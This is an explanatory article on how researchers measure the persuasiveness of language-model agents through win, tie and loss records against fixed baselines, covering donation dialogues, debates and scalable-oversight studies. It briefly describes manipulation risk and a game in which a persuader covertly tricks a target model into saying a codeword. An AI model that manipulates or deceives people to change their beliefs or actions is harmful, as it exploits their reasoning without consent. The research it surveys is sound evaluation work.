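# Measuring how persuasive language-model agents are by wins, ties and losses against fixed baseline agents

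## What does it mean for one dialogue agent to win at persuasion?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds conversations. Most new ones run on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text. Developers build some agents to persuade people, for instance to give to a charity, keep up a medical treatment or buy a product. A common way to measure how well such an agent persuades is to test it against a second agent that never changes. Researchers run both on many scenarios and report the shares that the tested agent wins, ties and loses.

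A record of wins, ties and losses measures different things depending on how "persuasion" is defined. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines it as a deliberate effort to influence, through communication, what another party thinks or does, whether or not it succeeds. This includes both rational persuasion, which works openly through arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits the other party's reasoning, for example by deception. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) also treats persuasion as an attempt that may fail. So a "win" can mean that an agent made the better attempt or that it changed somebody's mind, and published studies use the word for both.

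### Two agents and a reluctant donor

Suppose Dana has just earned $2 for an online survey and does not want to give any of it away. A research team wants to measure how good its new agent, A, is at persuading people like Dana to donate to a children's charity. A is the persuader, the agent whose ability is being measured, and Dana is the target. The team compares A with an older agent, B, whose model, prompt and settings it never changes. B is called a fixed baseline because every agent the team tests is compared with the same version of it.

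Dana tells each agent that she doubts the money would reach a child. Agent A asks what would reassure her, explains where the charity publishes its accounts and suggests giving 20 cents. Agent B answers that children are suffering and every dollar helps. Dana keeps her $2 both times. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads the two conversations and decides that A was more persuasive. The team records a win for A even though neither agent got a donation.

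A real Dana could not come fresh to both conversations, because the first would affect the second. The team could instead use a simulated target, a language model playing a reluctant donor, which the team can restart from identical instructions any number of times. Alternatively, the team could give each agent the same conversation up to the point where Dana voices her doubt and ask only for the next message.

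### Three contests that all report wins

The contest in the example is a side-by-side comparison. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen version, in which each agent received the same scenario, goal and earlier dialogue, and wrote one reply. A language model then judged the two replies without knowing which agent had written which. The baseline and the judge also stayed fixed, so only the new reply differed. The judge could call both replies acceptable or both unacceptable, and either verdict counted as a tie. The result was also a tie if reversing the order of the replies produced a contradictory verdict. Neither reply was sent to a target, so this test could not have recorded a change of mind. Comparing whole dialogues includes the target's responses but gives less control, since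 Dana's second remark depends on what the agent said to her first.

In a debate, by contrast, the two agents argue opposite sides. A would urge Dana to donate, B would urge her to keep her money, and a judge would hear both. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models defended different answers to a reading-comprehension question before a judge who had not seen the text. A debater's win rate was how often the judge picked its answer. The question, the number of rounds, the word limit and the judge stay fixed, but the opponent's words vary even when the opponent is a fixed baseline, because it responds to what the other debater says. Some answers are also easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues swapped the sides and averaged the two results. Their judge had to choose one answer, so no single verdict could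 be a tie.

Other debates do allow ties. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to vote before and after a debate. The side that more votes had moved towards won, and equal movement would be a tie. They point out that a debate has no correct answer and, unlike a game of Go, no rule that settles the winner. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, supplied such a rule, under which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. If neither had happened after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a human was taking part, they recorded a draw.

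In the remaining kind, the fixed-target contest, every persuader tries to persuade the same fixed agent and wins if that target yields. One example is MakeMeSay, a game from OpenAI that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, in which the persuader has a secret codeword and wins if the target says it without noticing the trick. For this and six other tests, they used a single dated version of GPT-4.1-mini as the target for all fifteen persuaders. Only the persuader and the resulting conversation vary. A single game cannot end in a tie, because the target either yields or does not. Ties appear only when researchers compare two persuaders' results and find that both succeeded or both failed.

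Under that last measure, a fixed-target contest, A and B tied because neither got any money from Dana. A side-by-side comparison of the same two conversations would count as a win for A.

### Rates and outcomes

Suppose the team repeats its test with 100 simulated targets, all as stubborn as Dana. Before and after each dialogue, the target rates its willingness to donate from 1 (none) to 5 (certain). The judge compares A's dialogue with B's each time.

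| Measure | Calculation | Agent A in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | wins divided by all comparisons | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| Tie rate | ties divided by all comparisons | 30 of 100, or 30% |
| Loss rate | losses divided by all comparisons | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Success rate | dialogues in which the target ends up agreeing or acting as the persuader wanted, divided by all dialogues | 0 of 100, or 0% |
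| Attitude change | stated view after the dialogue minus stated view before it, averaged over targets | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A beat the baseline, B, far more often than it lost, but it persuaded nobody. Both results can be true because the top three rows compare A with B, and A can win that comparison by making a better attempt, even an unsuccessful one. The success rate and the attitude change describe what happened to the targets and don't depend on B.

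When the judge must always pick a winner, a 50% win rate means the two agents are level. Here the judge could also call a tie, and A's 50% win rate put it ahead, with 50 wins to B's 20. There are several ways to count ties in a single score, and they can make the same record look quite different.

Success rate and attitude change can also diverge. A target may refuse to donate but still become more favorable to the idea, which is why Nozue and colleagues measured how far stated intentions had moved in the dialogues that failed. Definitions of success vary as well. They required an explicit intention to donate, while some earlier work accepted any positive response. A high success rate is weak evidence of persuasion if most of the targets would have donated without being asked. Attitude change takes the starting point into account, but it relies on what targets say about themselves.

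### Why researchers compare instead of scoring

One obstacle to measuring each agent's persuasiveness directly, instead of counting wins, is that persuasiveness has no natural unit. The nine published tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues brought together report their results in dollars donated, points on an intention scale from −6 to +6, share of games won, marks on a five-point rubric, and other measures. These measures can't be converted into one another, and there is no gold standard to check any of them against. In *Must Read*, their survey of computational persuasion, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) also note that persuasiveness is hard to standardise across domains.

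Persuasiveness has no unit of measurement, but one text can be compared with another. *Differential Bias* (2022) describes this approach in argumentation research, citing a task Habernal and Gurevych proposed in 2016 of choosing the more convincing of two arguments for the same side of an issue. Many such choices can be combined to rank all the arguments. Comparing agents with a fixed baseline works similarly, except that one side of every comparison is always the same.

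Comparing is also easier than scoring. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) points out that people who rate dialogues out of five have to keep the same standard from the first to the last, which they don't need to do when choosing the better of two. Pauli and colleagues found it hard to sort persuasive language into fine categories and argued that judging which of two texts has more of it is much easier. Scores also tend to cluster, which makes differences easy to overlook. When Wang and colleagues had listeners compare single debate speeches, their system averaged 3.69 for persuasiveness and the baseline 3.54. But when asked which speech was better, listeners preferred the new system in 45% of cases and the baseline in 28%. The researchers suspect that people mostly gave 3s and 4s regardless of what they thought.

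Language models acting as judges show the same pattern. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which covers personalisation rather than persuasion, tested five of them on 403 pairs of responses in which only one response made appropriate use of what was known about the user. When the models scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they gave the right one a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and scored the two equally in 35.9%. When they were given both together, they chose the right one in 89.0% of pairs.

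However, a judge who has to choose will name a winner even when the two options barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The same models still named winners when they compared the answers directly, and on many questions with almost no gap in scores, the winner changed from one run to the next. Some of the differences that appeared in this easier task were therefore produced by the task itself. Allowing ties is a partial remedy. Pauli and colleagues instead left out the neutral option because they wanted their annotators' intuition even on close pairs. They accepted that an average near zero could then mean either that two texts were about equally persuasive or that the annotators disagreed.

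### Why measure persuasive ability at all

Much of the interest is practical. Nozue and colleagues list customer support, sales promotion and healthcare among the uses for persuasive agents. Bozdag and colleagues cite estimates that activities involving persuasion make up nearly a quarter of US economic output. A team building an agent to encourage vaccination needs to know whether this month's version is more persuasive than last month's.

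The other reason is the risk of manipulation. The skill that helps an agent persuade a patient to finish a course of treatment could also help a fraudster steal from the same patient. Nozue and colleagues regard their own agent's success with people who were unwilling to donate as a cause for concern as well as an achievement. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing risks that include harmful manipulation.

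Both purposes call for frequent testing, but experiments with people are slow and expensive. They also face ethical limits, since few review boards would let a team expose the public to an agent skilled at deception. The review *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* counts 30 fully automated methods in 27 papers, which helps explain why so many of the targets and judges in this field are language models.

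Several of these tests take their scenarios from two collections of dialogues. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) presented PersuasionForGood, a set of 1,017 online conversations in which one paid participant tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children; 54% of the targets donated. *Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented DailyPersuasion, which covers 13,000 scenarios in 35 domains of daily life, but the language model GPT-4 wrote both sides of every conversation, so the dataset includes no decisions by real people.

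## How is an agent compared with a fixed baseline?

In a side-by-side comparison, the verdict should depend only on what the two agents wrote. Anything else that could sway the judge, such as the scenario, the earlier conversation or the order of the two texts, must be the same for both agents or cancel out over many comparisons. Nozue and colleagues tested the same agents in two kinds of comparison and also measured how often they persuaded a simulated target, which makes their study a good one to follow step by step.

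### The tested agent and its baselines

The study tested whether a language model persuades better when it can choose from a longer list of strategies. All five agents ran on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions, so any difference in their results comes from the instructions or from chance.

Two of the agents served as fixed baselines. The first, Simple, received the task and the conversation so far, and had to reply with one short, persuasive sentence. The second, ProCoT-p4g, also received the names of ten strategies from the PersuasionForGood donation dataset, such as "foot in the door" (asking for something small first and for more later). It had to analyze the conversation in writing, then pick a strategy, then write its reply.

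The main tested agent, ProCoT-rich-desc, worked in the same way but chose from 31 strategies, each with a short description. The added strategies come from communication theory, social psychology and behavioral economics. They include "door in the face", which means first making a request so large that the target will refuse it and then a moderate one, and scarcity, which means stressing that an offer is limited.

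### From a scenario to a verdict

To compare single replies, the researchers drew 1,000 of DailyPersuasion's 13,000 scenarios at random, took one dialogue from each, and cut it at a random point. Both agents received the same background, goal and history up to the cut, and each wrote the persuader's next message. In 174 cases the cut came before the first message, so the agents opened the conversation.

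The mix of scenarios affects the result. This sample had 157 scenarios about education but only four about law. Against ProCoT-p4g, the tested agent won 61.1% of the 18 marketing scenarios and lost 16.7%, while it won 26.4% of the 53 ecology scenarios and lost 35.8%. With a larger share of ecology scenarios, the agent would probably have had a lower win rate against the same baseline, so a team comparing several agents with one baseline also needs to keep the scenarios fixed.

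The researchers then hid which agent had written each reply. They removed the analysis and strategy name that the strategy-choosing agents produced with each reply, and labeled the two replies X and Y at random. The judge was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers told it to imagine two parallel universes in which the conversation continued differently, summarize and compare them, and name a winner only if one was "clearly better".

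The judge's criteria included persuasiveness, relevance, emotional factors, factual correctness and an overall evaluation. A win in this test therefore means that o3 rated the reply better overall, and an agent could win by being more accurate or relevant without being more persuasive.

Finally, o3 judged each pair of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time. This controls for position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. An agent won only if o3 chose it both times, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

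Showing each pair once, in random order, also keeps position bias from favoring either agent overall, but it produces a different record. Suppose a judge prefers agent A in 40 of 100 pairs and agent B in 20, and picks whichever reply comes first in the other 40. With a single random order, those 40 pairs split about evenly, so A has roughly 60 wins and 40 losses. With both orders, the judge contradicts itself on those 40 pairs and they count as ties, so A has 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses. A leads by 20 either way, but its win rate is about 60% with a single order and 40% with both. When pairs are judged in both orders, ties also include pairs the judge considered equal, and Nozue and colleagues report a single figure for both kinds of tie.

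### What the two comparisons found

The researchers also had two human annotators each read 300 pairs of whole donation dialogues and choose the more persuasive dialogue in each pair. Here are the results of all three contests for ProCoT-rich-desc.

| Baseline | What the judge compared | Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCoT-p4g | Whole donation dialogues | Two people | 72.5% | 8.8% | 18.7% |
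| Simple | Single replies, DailyPersuasion | o3 | 54.4% | 30.4% | 15.2% |
| ProCoT-p4g | Single replies, DailyPersuasion | o3 | 35.1% | 39.2% | 25.7% |

The percentages from the human annotators match 435 wins, 53 ties and 112 losses out of 600, so each pair apparently counts twice, once for each annotator. The annotators came from Tohoku University and PKSHA Technology, where the researchers also work. Agreement between annotators was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.375, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

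The first and last rows don't show that people and o3 disagree about the same two agents, because the experiments differed in more than the judge. The people judged conversations about one charity, while o3 judged replies in 35 domains. The people also saw how each conversation developed, whereas o3 saw only one sentence from each agent, and two sentences written for the same moment often differ little. The main donation experiment was in Japanese, and the DailyPersuasion replies were in English. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between 72.5% and 35.1%, however reliable the judges are. Isolating the effect of the judge would require o3 to judge the donation dialogues too, or people to judge the single replies.

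The o3 results also don't show why the tested agent won more often than it lost. It used one of the added strategies in 327 of the 1,000 scenarios, where it won 35.2% against ProCoT-p4g, tied 35.5% and lost 29.4%. Subtracting these cases from the total shows that in the other 673, where it relied on strategies its opponent also had, it won about 35% and lost about 24%. Its lead was therefore larger without the new strategies. Nozue and colleagues conclude that the additions help, but these figures don't show that they were the source of the agent's advantage. The agent may have used the new strategies in harder scenarios, which would make this comparison unfair to them.

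### The same agents measured by success

The donation experiment also measured the success rate with simulated targets. The researchers built 300 targets from the recorded ages, incomes, religions, personalities and other attributes of real PersuasionForGood participants, and GPT-4o played each one. Every target began with one of five attitudes to donating, from very keen to explicitly unwilling. After each turn, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, took the target's role and answered ten times whether it would donate. The dialogue counted as a success once most of the ten answers were a clear yes, and as a failure if that had not happened after ten turns.

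| Target's starting attitude | Number of targets | Simple | ProCoT-p4g | ProCoT-rich-desc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen or very keen | 129 | 123 | 128 | 126 |
| Undecided | 56 | 25 | 45 | 50 |
| Reluctant | 53 | 13 | 34 | 43 |
| Explicitly unwilling | 62 | 5 | 21 | 31 |
| All | 300 | 166 (55.3%) | 228 (76.0%) | 250 (83.3%) |

All three agents persuaded nearly all of the 43% of targets who were keen to begin with. The tested agent's lead came from the other targets, especially the reluctant and unwilling ones. Descriptions of the strategies made little difference. An agent given only the names of the 31 strategies persuaded 83.0% of targets, and adding descriptions to the ten original strategies lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 70.7%.

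The tested agent's advantage over ProCoT-p4g looks much smaller here than in the human comparison. It succeeded with 22 more of the 300 targets, a difference of 7.3 percentage points, while the annotators preferred its dialogues in 72.5% of pairs, almost four times as often as the baseline's. ProCoT-p4g failed with only 24% of targets, so the tested agent could have had the better outcome in at most 24% of pairs. If the annotators read these same 300 pairs, then in at least 48.5% of all pairs they preferred the tested agent even though it had done no better at getting a donation, so they must have been responding largely to how it argued.

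When the researchers repeated the donation experiment in English, the three agents ranked in the same order but every success rate fell. The tested agent succeeded with 60.3% of targets, ProCoT-p4g with 51.3% and Simple with 43.7%. None of the 62 unwilling targets agreed to donate after talking to Simple. The researchers suspect that the simulated targets were more receptive in Japanese. Because a success rate depends on the simulated targets as well as the persuader, an agent's rate means little without a baseline tested on the same targets.

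### An earlier version of the method

Jin and colleagues, who created the DailyPersuasion dataset, had used a similar test in 2024 to evaluate PersuGPT, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on it. Before each reply, PersuGPT wrote down what the target seemed to want and which strategy would suit. The fixed baseline was a set of replies by GPT-4, then a leading model, which was instructed to reason about strategy in the same way. Each tested model replied at the same point in the same conversation as GPT-4, and ChatGPT compared the two replies twice, once in each order.

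PersuGPT's win rate against the baseline was 60.4%, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4 without the strategy reasoning, 42.0% for ChatGPT, and 20.1% for LLaMA-2, the model the researchers trained to make PersuGPT. The main benefit of a fixed baseline is that it put these four models on a single scale without comparing them directly with one another. Three human annotators, who rated replies from 1 to 5, also put PersuGPT ahead of the baseline, by 4.35 to 4.17.

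PersuGPT's results have no column for ties, and the paper gives no rule for pairs on which ChatGPT's verdict changed when the order changed. The judging instructions printed in the paper are the ones GPT-4 used to compare conversations during PersuGPT's training. They allowed only two answers and included a threat of punishment for any other. Nozue and colleagues adapted their own judge's instructions from this paper and added the two labels for comparable replies. PersuGPT's 60.4% can't be compared with the later agent's 54.4% or 35.1%, because those figures come from a test with ties, a different judge and weaker or stronger baselines.

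A win rate can be hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues trained PersuGPT further on increasing numbers of charity conversations from PersuasionForGood, expecting it to adapt to the domain. Its wording did move closer to that of the human persuaders, but its win rate on those conversations fell from 82.2% to 55.0%.

They suggest that specializing in one scenario may have made the model less persuasive in general, or may only have removed a style that ChatGPT, the judge, happened to rate highly. Only the first would be a real decline in ability, but the win rate would fall in either case. Some of the fall may also have a simpler cause. The baseline in this test was apparently the human persuader's original reply, so a model that learned to copy those replies perfectly would score 50%, however persuasive they were. The win rate could therefore fall just because the model had become more like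 its baseline.

### One reply or a whole dialogue

Judging one reply at a time tightly controls the comparison, but the judge has to guess what the reply would have led to. This affected the tested agent most when it spoke first. In the 174 scenarios where the agents had to open the conversation, it won 24.1% against ProCoT-p4g, tied 28.2% and lost 47.7%. The tested agent almost always began with a question, while the baseline went straight to an argument.

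In one of these scenarios, Nina's friends are planning a surprise party at a bowling alley, and the agent has to persuade them to hold a karaoke night instead. The tested agent asked what they thought Nina would enjoy most. The baseline said that Nina loves singing and would feel celebrated. The judge chose the baseline because it had already given an argument, while the question only prepared for one. In another scenario, the agent has to persuade a skeptical colleague named Jane to invest in data analysis. The tested agent asked what concerned her most, and the judge chose it because asking is a good way to begin. Questions of this kind appeared in 97.6% of the tested agent's winning openings and 98.8% of its losing ones, so asking a question did not by itself decide the result. A question's usefulness depends on the answer and what the agent does with it, but the test stopped before the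 agent received an answer.

Those openings occurred in 17% of the scenarios but accounted for almost a third of the tested agent's losses to ProCoT-p4g. Without those scenarios, the agent wins 37.4%, ties 41.5% and loses 21.1%, and its lead over the baseline grows from 9.4 to 16.3 percentage points. Nozue and colleagues attribute these losses to the agent choosing the same kind of opening regardless of the situation. The bowling example supports this explanation, since the scenario already contained most of what the agent asked about. But the test could not have detected any later benefit from asking.

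Judging a single reply also misses faults that build up over a conversation. The annotators rated the realism of the tested agent's donation dialogues 3.73 out of 5 on average, and complained that the agent kept using similar expressions. Many of the failed dialogues consisted of little more than repeated emotional appeals and requests for a small donation, though each message might have seemed good on its own. In the DailyPersuasion test, GPT-4 had written the earlier messages, so the agent wasn't judged on how the conversation had gone so far.

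Those borrowed conversations have their own problems. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind*, point out that the target in DailyPersuasion often asks the question that the persuader's next strategy answers. They had GPT-3.5 read the dialogues in the target's role, and it answered that it was persuaded in 90.8% of them. The figure dropped to 54.8% when it first had to work out the target's beliefs and desires and check whether the persuader had addressed them. For the real conversations in PersuasionForGood, the same change lowered the figure only from 88.9% to 79.9%. When a target volunteers the right question, an agent has little chance to show that it can uncover a hidden objection.

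Zhang and Zhou created CToMPersu, a dataset in which the persuader has to infer what the target thinks. They used it to test three models on single replies and on whole conversations with a simulated target. GPT-4o's single replies scored highest for persuasiveness, averaging 8.17 out of 10, and those of the older GPT-3.5 scored lowest, averaging 7.94. In whole conversations, however, GPT-3.5 had the highest success rate, at 15.0% against 13.3% for GPT-4o. The difference is only nine of the 525 test dialogues, and the researchers suspect that their instructions and the limit on turns influenced it. This is too small to show that GPT-3.5 is the better persuader, but GPT-4o's higher-scoring replies did not lead to more agreement.

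*MA²P* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) compared whole dialogues, using scenarios from CToMPersu. Its system adds steps to an existing model, such as inferring the target's concerns, choosing a strategy and keeping notes. The baseline is the same model without these steps. Both versions talked to the same simulated target for up to four turns. A judge then read the two dialogues in random order, without labels, and decided whether the second was better than the first, comparable or worse. The added steps raised the success rate for all five models tested, for example from 45% to 79% for GPT-4o-mini, and both the model judge and the human evaluators preferred the resulting dialogues.

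A judge who reads whole dialogues can see whether the target gave in, and may prefer one dialogue partly because of its ending. A team can also collect separate verdicts on single responses and whole dialogues. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), which is about comforting people rather than persuading them, used five annotators for both kinds of verdict and recorded a tie whenever no option received at least three votes. The same design would suit a persuasive agent that opens with questions, because it could show whether the agent loses the first exchange but has the better conversation overall.

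## How do two agents debate for a judge's verdict?

A debate tests whether an agent can find the weak points in its opponent's case and defend its own, which comparing single replies side by side can't do. But an agent may win just because its position was easier to defend.

### Why each agent argues both sides

Suppose agents A and B debate whether Dana should give some of her $2 to the charity. Most judges feel that people may keep what they earn, so keeping the money is easier to defend. A wins 80 of 100 debates when it argues for keeping the money, but only 40 of 100 when it argues for donating. A team that had A argue only one side would think it far better than B if that side was keeping the money, and worse if it was donating.

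Khan and colleagues, whose debaters defended rival answers to questions about a story, solved this problem by having each pair debate every question twice, with the answers swapped. They then averaged each debater's two win rates, written ω:

average win rate of A = ½ × (ω when A defends answer 1 + ω when A defends answer 2)

If the average is above ½, A is more persuasive than B. In the invented example, the average is ½ × (80% + 40%) = 60%.

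Averaging works because A has the easier position in half of the debates and its opponent has it in the other half. Here, the choice of side moves A's win rate 20 points up or down from 60%, and the two effects cancel. They cannot fully cancel once a win rate reaches 0% or 100%. If keeping the money were so easy to defend that whoever argued for it always won, A would win every debate on that side and none on the other. Its average would be 50%, the same as if the agents were equally good. Swapping sides would still be fair to both agents, but the debates would no longer show which was better.

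Speaking order can matter too. Khan and colleagues had both debaters write each round's arguments at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, so the judge could read the same debate in either order. When debaters take turns, the order is fixed because the second speaker replies to the first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates among four models in both formats. When the models took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings.

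In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between the two formats in how often the judge picked the correct answer. Both findings can be true, because if the second speaker has the correct answer half the time, a preference for second speakers helps the judge in those debates and misleads it in the others. The judge's accuracy may therefore barely change, even though speaking order decides many of the debates.

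### Whether better debaters help the judge find the truth

Khan and colleagues tested whether a debate could help a judge answer questions it couldn't answer alone. The questions were about a story that only the debaters had read, but they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time with debates, compared with 48% without any help. Human judges did so 88% of the time with debates, compared with 60% without help.

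The researchers then tested whether more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. They created 20 debaters from four models, in some cases by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most persuasive. They rated the debaters by their wins against one another and had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Debaters did better when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones.

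When a single model argued for an answer with no opponent, more persuasive models instead made the judge less accurate, because they improved most at defending wrong answers. Persuasiveness therefore helped the judge only when an equally able opponent could challenge it. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer made a weak case, often by choosing quotations poorly.

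Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with five debaters on a wider range of tasks and found a smaller effect. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate mainly when they could read an article that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. The researchers suggest that a judge depends less on the debaters when it can work out the answer itself. A contest on such questions may therefore show little difference between two debaters even if one is much more skilled.

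A later experiment recorded judges' beliefs before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single model argued for one statement, the share did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

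Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall. The benefit that Khan and colleagues found for model judges may therefore not hold when the debaters have no private source to quote from.

### A debating system and its fixed baseline

The debates that tested judges' accuracy were about questions with correct answers. Wang and colleagues instead studied competitive debate, where whoever sways the audience wins. They built TreeDebater and tested it against a fixed baseline, Agent4Debate.

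*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent4Debate, a system that divides the work among four cooperating agents: one searches for evidence, one plans the case, one writes the speech, and one reviews drafts until they are good enough. Agent4Debate first faced a simpler system in 20 debates, arguing for and against the motions equally often. An automatic judge evaluated each debate three times, giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agent4Debate averaged 2.62 out of 3 points. It then faced experienced human debaters in 30 debates, in which three human judges gave it an average of 1.78 points to the humans' 1.22.

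Agent4Debate earned that record in Chinese debates with earlier models, so it may be a less demanding baseline in other settings. In the TreeDebater experiments, 23% of the debates in which it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash contained speeches in the wrong format, often because it delivered the reviewer's feedback as its speech. Wang and colleagues left those debates out of the human evaluation, so those results don't reflect these failures.

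TreeDebater prepares for a debate much as human debaters do, by rehearsing the likely exchanges. For each claim it might make, it builds a tree of possible objections, replies to those objections, and so on. Two small language models score how well each argument supports its own side and how much it damages the argument it answers. TreeDebater combines the scores as follows:

strength of a claim = its own score − γ × strength of the opponent's best reply

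The strength of that reply depends on the best answer to it, so the calculation can extend several moves ahead. The factor γ gives later moves less weight, because a debater may not follow up every point. Suppose γ is 0.5. A claim that scores 0.8 but faces an objection with a strength of 0.6 has a final score of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. A claim that scores 0.7 but faces an objection with a strength of 0.2 is the better choice, because its final score is 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The scores are rough. When tested on human ratings with three levels of impact, the scoring models predicted the right level for 67% of supporting arguments and 72% of attacks.

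During the debate, TreeDebater keeps a second tree that records each side's claims and the attacks on them. This helps it decide whether to make a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack the opponent or answer an attack. A simulated audience then comments on a draft of the speech, and a speech program estimates how long it would take to deliver, so TreeDebater can adjust the length.

TreeDebater and the baseline ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in one experiment and DeepSeek-V3 in the next, with the same search engine and similar instructions. The model therefore can't explain a difference between them within either experiment. But the baseline changed with the model, so a better result with DeepSeek than with Gemini wouldn't show that TreeDebater debates better on DeepSeek, because its opponent might have been weaker.

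Each side had four minutes for an opening speech, four for a rebuttal and two for a closing speech. The researchers collected 52 motions and asked two expert debaters how polarizing each motion was. They kept 13 of the less divisive ones, such as whether partners should share dating expenses equally. Listeners are probably easier to persuade on such topics than on strongly divisive ones.

### Comparing the next speech in a frozen debate

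Wang and colleagues first compared single speeches. They ran a debate between the two systems, stopped it before a chosen stage, and had both systems write the next speech for the same side. For example, both systems might receive the same opening speech in favor of a motion and each write the opening speech against it. Paid listeners in the United States heard the debate so far and both versions of the next speech in random order, then chose the better one or called a tie.

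| Speech | TreeDebater's wins, ties and losses with Gemini | With DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, for the motion | 5, 3, 3 | 8, 2, 1 |
| Opening, against | 6, 1, 4 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Rebuttal, for | 2, 6, 1 | 8, 1, 2 |
| Rebuttal, against | 2, 3, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Closing, for | 7, 1, 3 | 3, 5, 3 |
| Closing, against | 5, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 1 |
| All speeches | 27, 16, 17 | 33, 20, 13 |

With Gemini, TreeDebater won 45% of the comparisons and lost 28%, as mentioned earlier. With DeepSeek, it won 50% and lost 20%. It won more often than it lost in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, stage and side. The exceptions were Gemini rebuttals against the motion, where it lost more often than it won, and DeepSeek closings for the motion, where it won and lost equally often. The paper reports 11 of 12, which is correct for the listeners' average ratings but not for wins and losses.

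With Gemini, TreeDebater had 10 more wins than losses, and eight of those came from closing speeches, where the baseline most often ran over time. Only 13.5% of the baseline's closing speeches with Gemini fit into two minutes. The researchers cut the rest after the last full sentence that fit, so most closings lost their intended ending. One listener complained that a baseline closing seemed more like part of a rebuttal. Running over time is a fault in a timed debate, but it doesn't show that the baseline's arguments were less convincing.

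Overlong speeches don't explain most of TreeDebater's lead with DeepSeek. The baseline's closing speeches ran over the limit even more often, but at least 94% of its openings and rebuttals were within it. TreeDebater won 24 of the comparisons on openings and rebuttals and lost nine.

TreeDebater did less well in the Gemini rebuttals, winning four, tying nine and losing six, although keeping track of attacks and replies should help most at this stage. Listeners who preferred the baseline's rebuttal complained that TreeDebater was "too mean" or picked apart every detail. With only 19 comparisons, the result may be due to chance, but some listeners clearly disliked the more thorough attacks.

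Both versions defend the same side and follow the same speeches, so an easy motion helps neither system and there is no need to swap sides. The context isn't perfectly neutral, though, because in the later stages one system continues a case it began while the other takes over its rival's case. Random assignment of sides should balance this over many debates, but it may still affect individual comparisons.

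The larger limitation, as with single replies, is that nobody answers the speech. It may impress listeners even if its argument has a gap that a good opponent would exploit.

### Voting before and after a full debate

To include those answers, Wang and colleagues also ran complete 20-minute debates on four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek. They held each debate twice, with the sides swapped. Three listeners gave their opinion of the motion before and after each debate, from "highly against" to "highly support". Each vote counted for the system whose side the listener had moved towards.

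Voting twice matters because a single vote at the end would favor the side that listeners already agreed with. Suppose 70 of 100 listeners support a motion before the debate and 60 support it afterwards. The opposing side wins because it gained ten votes, even though most listeners still support the motion. But this method is biased against a popular side, which has more support to lose and less to gain, since listeners who already strongly support it can't move any further towards it.

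| Model | Votes that moved towards TreeDebater's side | Towards Agent4Debate's side | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 13% | about 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 30% | about 30% |

The paper doesn't report the votes that moved towards neither side, so the last column is the remainder after subtracting the others. With Gemini, TreeDebater attracted 3.5 times as many votes as the baseline, Agent4Debate, but there were only 24 votes, from eight debates with three listeners each. The percentages match 11 votes for TreeDebater, three for Agent4Debate and ten for neither.

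These are also shares of votes, not of debates won. Listeners gave their opinions on a five-point scale, so one who moved from "highly against" TreeDebater's position to "slightly against" it could apparently count as a vote for TreeDebater while still disagreeing.

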